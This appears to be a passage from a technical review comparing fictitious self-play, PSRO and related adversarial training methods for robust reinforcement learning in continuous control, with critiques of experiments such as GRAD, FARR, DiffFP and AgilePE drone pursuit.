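The paper should also say which kind of FSP it uses. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent versions often draw past policies at random, and Ding's *Reinforcement Learning* lists this version and NFSP as separate baselines. Ding measures exploitability exactly in small games and with a trained attacker in video games.

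### GRAD and disturbances that persist over time

For continuous control, some of the best evidence on game-based training comes from PSRO, which trains against a calculated mixture of stored policies. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, used it in a method called GRAD. They argue that most adversaries in this field are unrealistic because they can change direction completely from one step to the next, whereas a real wind tends to keep blowing the same way. Their adversary's disturbance $p_t$ has to satisfy two limits:

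$$\lVert p_t\rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert \le \bar\varepsilon.$$

The second limit is usually a fifth of the first. Switching from the strongest push left to the strongest push right then takes ten steps instead of one. This restriction can make the attack more effective, because a steady push is harder to balance against than one that keeps alternating. The adversary also has fewer possibilities to search.

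Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five simulated robots, with adversaries that disturbed the robot's observations, its actions or both. They trained new attackers from scratch against the finished agents and reported the median of ten training runs. Against persistent disturbances to observations, GRAD's average score was 45 per cent higher than that of the best competing method. On the humanoid, GRAD scored 40 per cent higher than the best competing method against persistent disturbances to actions, and 17 per cent higher against ordinary ones.

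The next table shows scores against an attacker whose disturbance had to stay close to the average of its last ten disturbances. PA-ATLA-PPO alternates between training an agent and training an adversary, much like RARL. WocaR-PPO trains an agent for an estimated worst case without a separate adversary.

| Robot | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
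| Walker | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better rival ranges from 5 per cent on the half-cheetah, which is within the reported variation, to 36 per cent on the humanoid. It also coped fairly well with changed physics. When the hopper's leg joint became stiffer, GRAD scored 2,692, compared with 2,359 for the better of two versions of a method designed to handle inaccurate simulators.

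Some of the advantage of GRAD, the game-based method, could come from longer training. It trained for 10 million steps on the three easier robots and 20 million on the other two, while the alternating baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the difficulty of the task. The convergence proof covers only discrete actions, although all five robots have continuous ones.

### FARR and impossible disturbances

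The partly cooperative reward keeps the adversary from becoming too strong, but the game is then no longer zero-sum. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, found a way to restrain the adversary without losing this property. They call a disturbance feasible if some policy could score at least $\lambda$ under it. In their method, FARR, the protagonist's payoff under disturbance $\theta$ is

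$$U^\lambda(\pi,\theta)=\begin{cases} C & \text{if } \max_{\pi'} U(\pi',\theta) < \lambda,\\ U(\pi,\theta) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $U$ is the normal score and $C$ is a very large number. The adversary receives the negative of this payoff, so choosing an impossible disturbance is always a mistake. Lanier and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the ordinary game restricted to feasible disturbances.

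In their example, a robot has to decide whether to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. An ordinary adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns not to try. With the penalty, the adversary puts it in the harder of the two open cabinets, so the robot learns to fetch it. The designer has to choose a threshold score but doesn't need to know in advance which disturbances are impossible.

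Lanier and colleagues tested FARR on a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker, with random forces pushing the robots along their path. The adversary chose the distribution of these forces and could make the task practically impossible. They tested each robot at three thresholds, from −1,000 to 1,000 for the half-cheetah and from 200 to 600 for the others. FARR was the only method that did well in every case, measured by its worst score under any feasible setting. Random disturbances and a regret-based adversary did about as well in a few cases, such as the hopper at a threshold of 600, while the ordinary zero-sum adversary consistently prevented learning.

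FARR needs a lot of computation. In each round, it trains a protagonist and three extra policies, which estimate the best possible score under three new disturbances. At 7 million steps per policy, a round on the half-cheetah takes 28 million steps, and a complete experiment took about 72 hours. FARR also picks new disturbances at random instead of training an adversary to find them, and random selection would work poorly if there were many settings to choose.

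Neither GRAD nor FARR was compared with FSP, so their results don't show whether PSRO's calculated weights are better than equal weights. The comparison would be easy to add, because PSRO with equal weights is fictitious play. FARR already uses classical fictitious play to solve the payoff table among stored policies. Its 2,000 rounds take about a second because they involve no reinforcement learning.

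### Other game-based methods

In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) keep only the current controller and adversary but change how the two learn. The adversary learns faster than the controller, and the critic's updates account for how both will respond. Training provably converges if it starts close enough to a suitable equilibrium.

In a pendulum task, Wang and colleagues played controllers from three training methods against adversaries from all three. The MAGICS controller won 67 to 79 per cent of games, depending on the adversary, compared with 53 to 60 per cent for standard adversarial training. With a stronger learning algorithm, its lead shrank to between 0.5 and 5.25 percentage points. They did not test fictitious self-play, so it is unclear whether their changes can replace a history of past opponents.

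*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) tested PSRO in three simple continuous games and estimated exploitability by training three attackers per agent for up to 100,000 episodes and keeping the best. By this measure, PSRO was more robust than two standard methods in which agents learn side by side. A version that saved samples by reusing data between players did worse until its exploration method was improved.

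Newer methods give the adversary other things to control. In *COvolve* (2026), language models generate the policies and the environments, and PSRO mixes them. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, the adversary alters the next state that a learned simulator predicts.

### Where fictitious play ranks in recent comparisons

Recent rankings come mostly from card and board games, and FSP rarely comes first. NFSP usually did worse than well-tuned PPO in the experiments by Rudolph and colleagues. In *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games with hidden information, two versions of NFSP played Texas hold'em against ReBeL, which combines learning with search. They typically failed to break even, although they had trained on 10 million samples and ReBeL on 5 million. *BluffJAX* uses an NFSP agent as the standard opponent for its other games, so NFSP is still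 useful as a baseline even where it isn't the strongest method.

*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) includes NFSP among five baselines and takes its settings from an earlier report on reproducing published results. This makes the comparison easy to repeat, but the borrowed settings may not suit every game. *RoboStriker* provides the only continuous-control ranking among these examples. Its adapted NFSP beat an FSP baseline in humanoid boxing, so performance differed between two versions of fictitious play.

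Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested fictitious co-play, which differs from fictitious self-play in that it trains an agent to cooperate with a varied pool of partners. In a cooking game, their attack placed up to three objects, such as onions or dishes, in unhelpful positions before the game began. After some extra self-play training, the co-play agents scored 121 under attack in one simple kitchen, compared with 37 for ordinary self-play agents. In the other five kitchens, training with varied partners protected agents less than training with varied starting positions. Both co-play and self-play agents scored below 40 there, while agents trained with varied starting positions scored between 88 and 154.

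In *DiffFP*, Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) use the same fictitious play loop to train all the methods they compare in continuous racing and pursuit games, and vary only the algorithm that learns the best response. Their experiments can therefore show which of these algorithms works best with fictitious play, but not whether another way of choosing opponents would have worked better.

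## Why it works less well in continuous control

FSP has a weaker record in continuous control, where actions are real numbers, than in card games, partly for theoretical reasons. Robinson's theorem covers games with finitely many actions, and dividing each action into steps helps little because a robot with 29 joints and ten torque settings per joint would have $10^{29}$ possible actions at every moment. Martin and Sandholm add that earlier methods for finding equilibria in continuous games usually cycle or diverge. In practice, most of the trouble comes from the training loop, which was designed for games where best responses and averages are much easier to compute.

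### Best responses that stop too early

The convergence theorem requires best responses that keep getting closer to exact, but in continuous control each one takes millions of simulated steps, and the designer has to stop training at some point. Karthikeyan and Pant point out that limiting the training in each round fills the pool with under-trained policies.

Suppose a simulated runner trains against a pool of 20 blockers, 12 of which were added before they had learned to stay on their feet. The runner can win 60 per cent of its games by walking to the finish line, without learning to get past anyone. If the training round ends at that point, the runner joins the pool of runners as a weak opponent, and the next blocker learns little from playing against it.

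The clearest sign of this problem is a score that is still rising when the round ends. A designer can check by training a finished response for a second full round against the same frozen opponents. If its score improves a lot, the rounds are too short. Another sign is a high win rate that comes mostly from opponents falling over or crashing on their own.

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds a policy to its side's pool only once its performance against the whole opposing pool passes a threshold, and then switches training to the other side. This keeps out policies that can barely fly a drone, but a policy can pass the threshold and still be far from a best response.

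### One peak between two good answers

Most neural policies for continuous actions draw each action from a Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian has only one peak, which is a problem when a bad action lies between two good ones.

Suppose a drone has to fly past a post while an opponent guards one side. The drone hits the post if it passes within 0.5 metres of its centre, and it can pass safely 1 metre to the left or right. It scores 1 for getting past on the unguarded side and 0 otherwise. Its best strategy is to pick a side at random, which scores 0.5 on average whichever side the opponent guards.

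Suppose that half of the drone's past best responses went left and half went right. An imitation network with a Gaussian output learns a mean of 0 metres, halfway between the two, and a standard deviation of about 1 metre. About 38 per cent of its flights then hit the post, and all of them do if the user always takes the mean action instead of sampling.

| Policy | Flights that hit the post | Average score against the best-placed guard |
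|---|---|---|
| Gaussian imitation of both sides | 38% | 0.31 |
| Mean action of that Gaussian | 100% | 0 |
| Always left | 0% | 0 |
| One past policy drawn at random per flight | 0% | 0.5 |

Drawing whole policies from the pool avoids the collision. If an imitation network does something that none of the policies it copies would do, or scores far below them against the same opponents, this kind of averaging is a likely cause.

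Having a single-peaked policy should be less of a problem for the best response itself. An agent that remembers the game so far never needs to randomise against a fixed mixture of opponents, so choosing one side is always good enough. Fictitious play can then build the two-sided mixture from one-sided policies over several rounds.

A learner that improves by small steps can struggle to switch sides. Suppose 70 per cent of the opponents in the pool guard the left, and the drone starts from a previous policy that passes left with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. It scores about 0.30 there and would score 0.70 on the right, but it would score almost nothing with its mean in the middle, so the learner stays on the left. A drone that keeps choosing the side most opponents guard is probably stuck for this reason. A simple check is to train a new policy from a random start, which may find the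 other side.

### Expensive rounds and early opponents that never leave

As Rudolph and colleagues note, fictitious play can converge slowly even in theory, and each round takes a lot of computation in continuous control. If each best response took eight hours to train, like the attackers that Gleave and colleagues trained, 100 rounds for two players would take 67 days. Even in rock-paper-scissors, 100 rounds with exact best responses still leave an exploitability of about 0.07.

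A faster simulator changes this calculation a lot. The net-carrying drones trained for 5 billion steps per side in about five and a half hours on one desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. But real robots and detailed physics simulators are much slower, so many projects can run only a handful of rounds.

With so few rounds, equal weights mean the agent keeps training against weak early opponents. This does more harm than in card games, where an early strategy is poor but still legal and coherent, because an untrained humanoid falls over. If the first ten policies in a pool can't stand up, equal weights still give them half the games after 20 rounds and a tenth after 100. Weighting each policy in proportion to its round number, which the convergence theorem allows, would cut these shares to 26 per cent and about 1 per cent.

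When this happens, the agent beats the pool comfortably on average but makes no progress against its newest members. The problem is visible in separate scores for old and new opponents, but not in the overall average.

### Adding an opponent that adapts during the round

In *Converging to Unexploitable Policies in Continuous Control Adversarial Games*, Goldstein and Brown (2022) identified slow convergence as a problem when two simulated bodies compete. Their method, AdaptFSP, trains the agent against the opponent's mixture of past policies, as in ordinary FSP, and also against a second learning agent that adapts to the first during the round.

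Suppose the opponent's average strategy in rock-paper-scissors is half rock and half paper. Ordinary fictitious play responds by always playing paper. If the agent instead plays half its games against this average and half against an adaptive opponent that always finds the best reply, always playing paper scores 0.5 against the average but −1 against the adaptive opponent's scissors, or −0.25 overall. Playing all three moves equally often scores 0, and no other strategy does better. The adaptive opponent therefore exposes the weakness of always playing paper within the same round, before any scissors policy has joined the pool.

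Adding an opponent that trains alongside the agent could help particularly in continuous control, because the agent would always have at least one current opponent, however weak the pool of past ones is. But it also brings back some of the instability of plain self-play, since that opponent keeps changing, and training it takes extra computation.

Goldstein and Brown tested AdaptFSP on random matrix games, Leduc poker and two continuous-control tasks, a soccer environment and Thou Shall Not Pass. In all four, AdaptFSP reached lower exploitability faster than ordinary FSP. That comparison doesn't show whether AdaptFSP would beat a simpler mixture that plays half its games against the opponent's latest version and half against the pool.

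### Diffusion policies as best responses

Karthikeyan and Pant's method, DiffFP, addresses the single peak by using a diffusion policy for each best response. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and turns it into an action through a series of small corrections, which a neural network calculates from the agent's observation. Because different noise can lead to different actions, a drone controlled this way could pass the post on the left in some flights and on the right in others, and rarely choose the middle.

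The network learns by imitating actions from the agent's own past play, which the program first improves. If $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in situation $s$, each improvement step replaces the action by

$$a + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In the example of the post, a stored pass at 0.6 metres to the left would move further left, and one at 0.6 metres to the right would move further right, so both peaks survive. The program also gives more weight to actions that earned high rewards. For the opponent's average, DiffFP draws past best responses from a pool instead of imitating them, so it avoids the collision problem there too.

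Karthikeyan and Pant compared DiffFP with three other learning algorithms in the same fictitious play loop. SAC (soft actor-critic) uses a Gaussian policy with a bonus for randomness, TD3 learns a single action for each situation, and QSM trains another kind of diffusion policy.

In the first test, two cars raced each other and had to learn to overtake and defend. DiffFP's exploitability fell faster and more steadily than the other methods', and the time its cars took to reach the goal fell from 80 steps to 45 over training. SAC and TD3 also appeared to converge to low exploitability, but TD3's cars often drove in circles without making progress, and SAC's frequently left the track.

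A car that drives in circles should lose to any opponent that follows the track, so its true exploitability must be high. Its measured exploitability was probably low because the learner searching for a best response couldn't drive properly either. Plotting progress along the track next to exploitability, as Karthikeyan and Pant did, or watching a few races is an easy way to catch this error.

They then ran 20 trials in which an attacking car started behind the leader, and another 20 in which the agent faced up to five unfamiliar opponents.

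| Measure | QSM | DiffFP |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker closed the gap or overtook | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Attacker crashed | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Average distance gained by the attacker | 8.3 m | 17.7 m |
| Crashes with unfamiliar opponents | 11 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average reward with unfamiliar opponents | 0.56 | 0.76 |

If the trials are independent, two equally good agents would differ by as much as 12 successes to 3 less than one time in 100. The difference in crashes with unfamiliar opponents would occur by chance about one time in 20, and the difference between one and four crashes by the attacker could easily be luck.

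These trials don't isolate the benefit of having several peaks, because QSM can represent them too. Karthikeyan and Pant attribute QSM's problems to its heavy reliance on accurate value estimates, because the estimates are noisy when the opponent changes. Stable learning may therefore explain DiffFP's lead over QSM better than the shape of the distribution does.

The second test used two games in which simulated particles chase or deceive each other. In the deception game, a team tries to reach a hidden target while misleading an adversary that is looking for the target. DiffFP's team won between 75 and 79 of 100 games against the other algorithms' adversaries. When DiffFP controlled the adversary, the other teams won between 50 and 63. SAC also came close to the best performance in these games, so its single-peaked Gaussian policies are not always a serious handicap.

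The results were more mixed in a game of tag, where three chasers try to catch one runner. DiffFP's runner escaped in 64 to 89 of 100 games, but its chasers caught SAC's runner 25 times, while QSM's chasers caught it 58 times. Karthikeyan and Pant suggest that policies that always choose the action with the highest estimated value do well as chasers, and that training against three chasers already gives the runner some of the variety that a population of opponents would provide.

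They also tried strengthening SAC's adversary in the deception game by training with two extra adversaries. The adversary's success against DiffFP rose by 90 per cent, although from a low level. A good result against a given set of opponents can therefore depend a great deal on how well those opponents were trained.

### When plain self-play came out ahead

*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) compared plain self-play, FSP and PFSP on a drone chase in which a pursuer tries to keep an evader in view and the evader tries to get out of sight. Plain self-play had the best average result for both roles. Each policy sets its drone's total thrust and three rotation rates, so no separate planner limits how sharply the drone can turn.

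The score is the share of time the evader spends inside the pursuer's field of view, which is 60 degrees wide and high and reaches 3 metres. Higher scores are better for the pursuer. Most of the reward is zero-sum, but both drones also lose points for speeding, jerky commands, and flying too close to the walls or each other, so the convergence theorem doesn't strictly apply.

In plain self-play, the latest pursuer and evader learn from the same games. In FSP, half of the parallel simulations train the pursuer against past evaders, drawn with equal probability, and the other half train the evader against past pursuers. Each FSP game therefore trains only one drone. To compensate, Tang and colleagues gave every role the same number of training samples, over 30,000 updates, so FSP needed about twice as much simulation as plain self-play. A comparison at equal simulation time would probably have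 been less favourable to FSP.

They trained each method twice, with different random seeds, and first tested the resulting agents against simple scripted opponents. The table shows the average share of time in view, followed by the standard deviation across the two runs.

| Training | Learned pursuer against scripted evader | Scripted pursuer against learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 84.9% ± 6.2 | 12.3% ± 1.1 |
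| FSP | 83.0% ± 7.4 | 6.1% ± 2.6 |
| PFSP | 86.9% ± 3.6 | 5.3% ± 0.3 |

The pursuers did about equally well. The scripted pursuer saw the evaders trained on past opponents half as often as it saw the plain self-play evader, which favours FSP. But the scripted pursuer flies at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and all the learned evaders escaped it most of the time. Tang and colleagues caution that it is too weak to show clear differences between the evaders.

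The next test paired every learned pursuer with every learned evader, including drones from other runs and other methods. It also included three classical guidance methods, which knew the evader's exact relative position even when it was out of view. Against the FSP evaders, the results were:

| Pursuer | Share of time in view | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit, which flies straight at the target | 37.6% | 26.8 |
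| Proportional navigation, which reacts to changes in the target's direction | 55.0% | 13.9 |
| Visual servoing, which keeps the target centred in view | 66.1% | 0.8 |
| Plain self-play | 68.2% | 12.5 |
| FSP | 70.2% | 7.4 |
| PFSP | 77.3% | 3.4 |

PFSP also had the best pursuer against its own evaders, as plain self-play did against its own. When Tang and colleagues weighted the three groups of evaders equally, plain self-play's pursuers ranked first overall. Its evaders also spent the least time in view on average. PFSP's pursuers did better than FSP's against every group of evaders, but which of the two methods had the better evaders depended on the pursuer.

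Plain self-play's overall lead as pursuer must come entirely from the games against its own group of evaders. It trailed PFSP by 9 percentage points against the FSP evaders and by some margin against the PFSP evaders, so it must have led PFSP by more than 9 points against its own evaders. Without those games, PFSP would have come first. The lead still has some value because plain self-play produced the hardest evaders to follow, but in half of its pairings with them, the two drones had trained together, so the pursuer was not facing an unfamiliar opponent.

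Plain self-play also showed signs of forgetting. In one run, the pursuer's score against a fixed evader saved after 10,000 updates fell from 72.8 to 53.6 per cent as training continued.

### What two training runs can show

Two runs per method are weak evidence about small differences. The standard deviation of two runs is the gap between them divided by $\sqrt 2$, so the individual results can be worked out from the table. The plain self-play pursuers kept the scripted evader in view about 89 and 81 per cent of the time, and the FSP pursuers about 88 and 78 per cent. Runs of the same method differed far more than the averages of the two methods did.

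The difference was even more striking with pure pursuit, which kept one FSP evader in view about 57 per cent of the time and the other about 19 per cent, although both had trained with the same method. A researcher who ran only one seed could have reported either number.

A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the plain self-play pursuer would extend 56 percentage points either side of its average of 84.9 per cent, well past the maximum possible score. To detect reliably a difference of 4 points, like the one between FSP and PFSP against the scripted evader, researchers would need roughly 35 runs per method. (The number is itself uncertain, because it relies on a spread estimated from two runs.)

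The result for evaders against the scripted pursuer is somewhat stronger. Both plain self-play evaders spent more time in view than any of the four trained by FSP or PFSP. If the training method made no difference, this would still happen one time in 15.

Defenders of FSP can therefore reply that the experiment hasn't established the ranking. They can also point out that drones trained by plain self-play did well on average but worse against an old opponent, as happened with AlphaStar. The remedy for AlphaStar was to mix the latest opponents with past ones, and Tang and colleagues did not test such a mixture.

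The tests also give limited evidence about exploitability, because they measured average time in view against a set of drones, and nobody trained a new attacker against the finished policies. The FSP policies tested were single networks from the end of training, not average strategies. The comparison of past versions covers only six saved stages per run, which is very few for fictitious play.

These are good reasons not to treat the result as a refutation of FSP, but they are not evidence for it. A user with the same budget who wanted a good average result would have done at least as well with plain self-play, using half the simulation and with no pool to manage. The case for FSP on this task depends on longer training or a stronger test, neither of which has been done yet.

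An earlier version of the paper describes a form of PFSP in which the pursuer focuses on past evaders it already handles well, and the evader on pursuers it often escapes. AlphaStar's default does the reverse, favouring opponents the agent loses to. If the final experiments used the same rule as the earlier version, they did not test the usual form of PFSP.

### From simulation to real flight

Tang and colleagues also flew their policies on real drones, but the trials they reported used a pair trained by plain self-play in a separate run. They chose this pair after preliminary flights with several policies. The drones flew in an arena 6 metres square and 2 metres high, where a motion-capture system supplied their positions. Each drone ran its policy on its onboard computer, with no further training after the simulation.

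All ten real flights, with 876 seconds of analysed flying time, ended without a crash, but with so few flights the true crash rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent. The pursuer kept the evader in view 64.1 per cent of the time, nearly the same as the 63.8 per cent in matching simulations, although results varied about three times as much between real flights as between simulated ones. The real evader was slower, with a typical top speed of 3.5 metres per second, compared with 4.2 in simulation.

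Some of the evader's tactics also carried over from simulation to real flight. In simulation, it dashed behind a scripted pursuer, slowed while the pursuer turned, then circled just outside the pursuer's view. In one real flight, it dashed towards a wall, reversed and slipped behind the pursuer in a similar way.

The flights are good evidence that policies that directly control thrust and rotation can work on real hardware. They provide no evidence about FSP, since neither drone used an FSP policy, and little about robustness, since each drone faced only the opponent it had trained with.

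### Net-carrying drones and the case for PFSP

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports a different result on a related task. Three drones, each carrying a circular net, try to catch a fourth within 10 seconds. The drones use the same kind of thrust and rotation commands as in *AgilePE*. Half of the training games are against the latest opponent and half are against past opponents chosen by PFSP, much like the best mixture in the AlphaStar comparison.

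The weighting also solves the problem of incompetent early opponents. The pursuers score 1 if the evader crashes, 0 if it escapes or one of them crashes, and between 0 and 1 if they catch it, with faster catches scoring higher. PFSP weights each past evader by the square of 1 minus the pursuers' score against it. An evader that always crashes therefore gets no weight, one that the pursuers always catch halfway through the game gets 0.25, and one that always escapes gets 1.

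For each pairing, the study ran 10,000 test games. The table shows how often the pursuers caught the evader.

| Pursuers' training | Scripted evader | Plain self-play evader | PFSP evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a scripted evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Plain self-play | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| PFSP | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

Pursuers that had trained only against a scripted evader were nearly helpless against the PFSP evader, and in 84 per cent of those games one of them crashed. Pursuers trained by plain self-play did better, but those trained with PFSP were far ahead of both. They were also far ahead against evaders trained by other methods, so familiarity with their own training partners can't explain the whole lead.

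All of these policies used Gaussian distributions, which have a single peak, and this did not prevent strong play. One reason may be that a drone in an open arena can usually move smoothly from one manoeuvre to another, with no obstacle in the way. The type of command mattered at least as much as the choice of opponents. PFSP pursuers that set their velocity, rather than their thrust and rotation, caught the PFSP evader in only 17.7 per cent of games.

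The contrast with *AgilePE* could have several causes. Its net-carrying drones played half their games against the latest opponent, and policies had to pass a test to join the opponent pool. The drones also worked in a team of three, against an evader that lost points for leaving a small central zone. *AgilePE* didn't test these features separately or include ordinary FSP, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from training against past opponents.

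The 10,000 games per pairing make the catch rates precise for those policies, but they don't show how much the rates would change if the training were repeated. All the tests were in simulation, with exact knowledge of every drone's position. The project had also trained or scripted the opponents for other purposes. A new evader trained only to escape the frozen PFSP pursuers would be a harder test, and training it would take a few hours at the simulator's reported speed.
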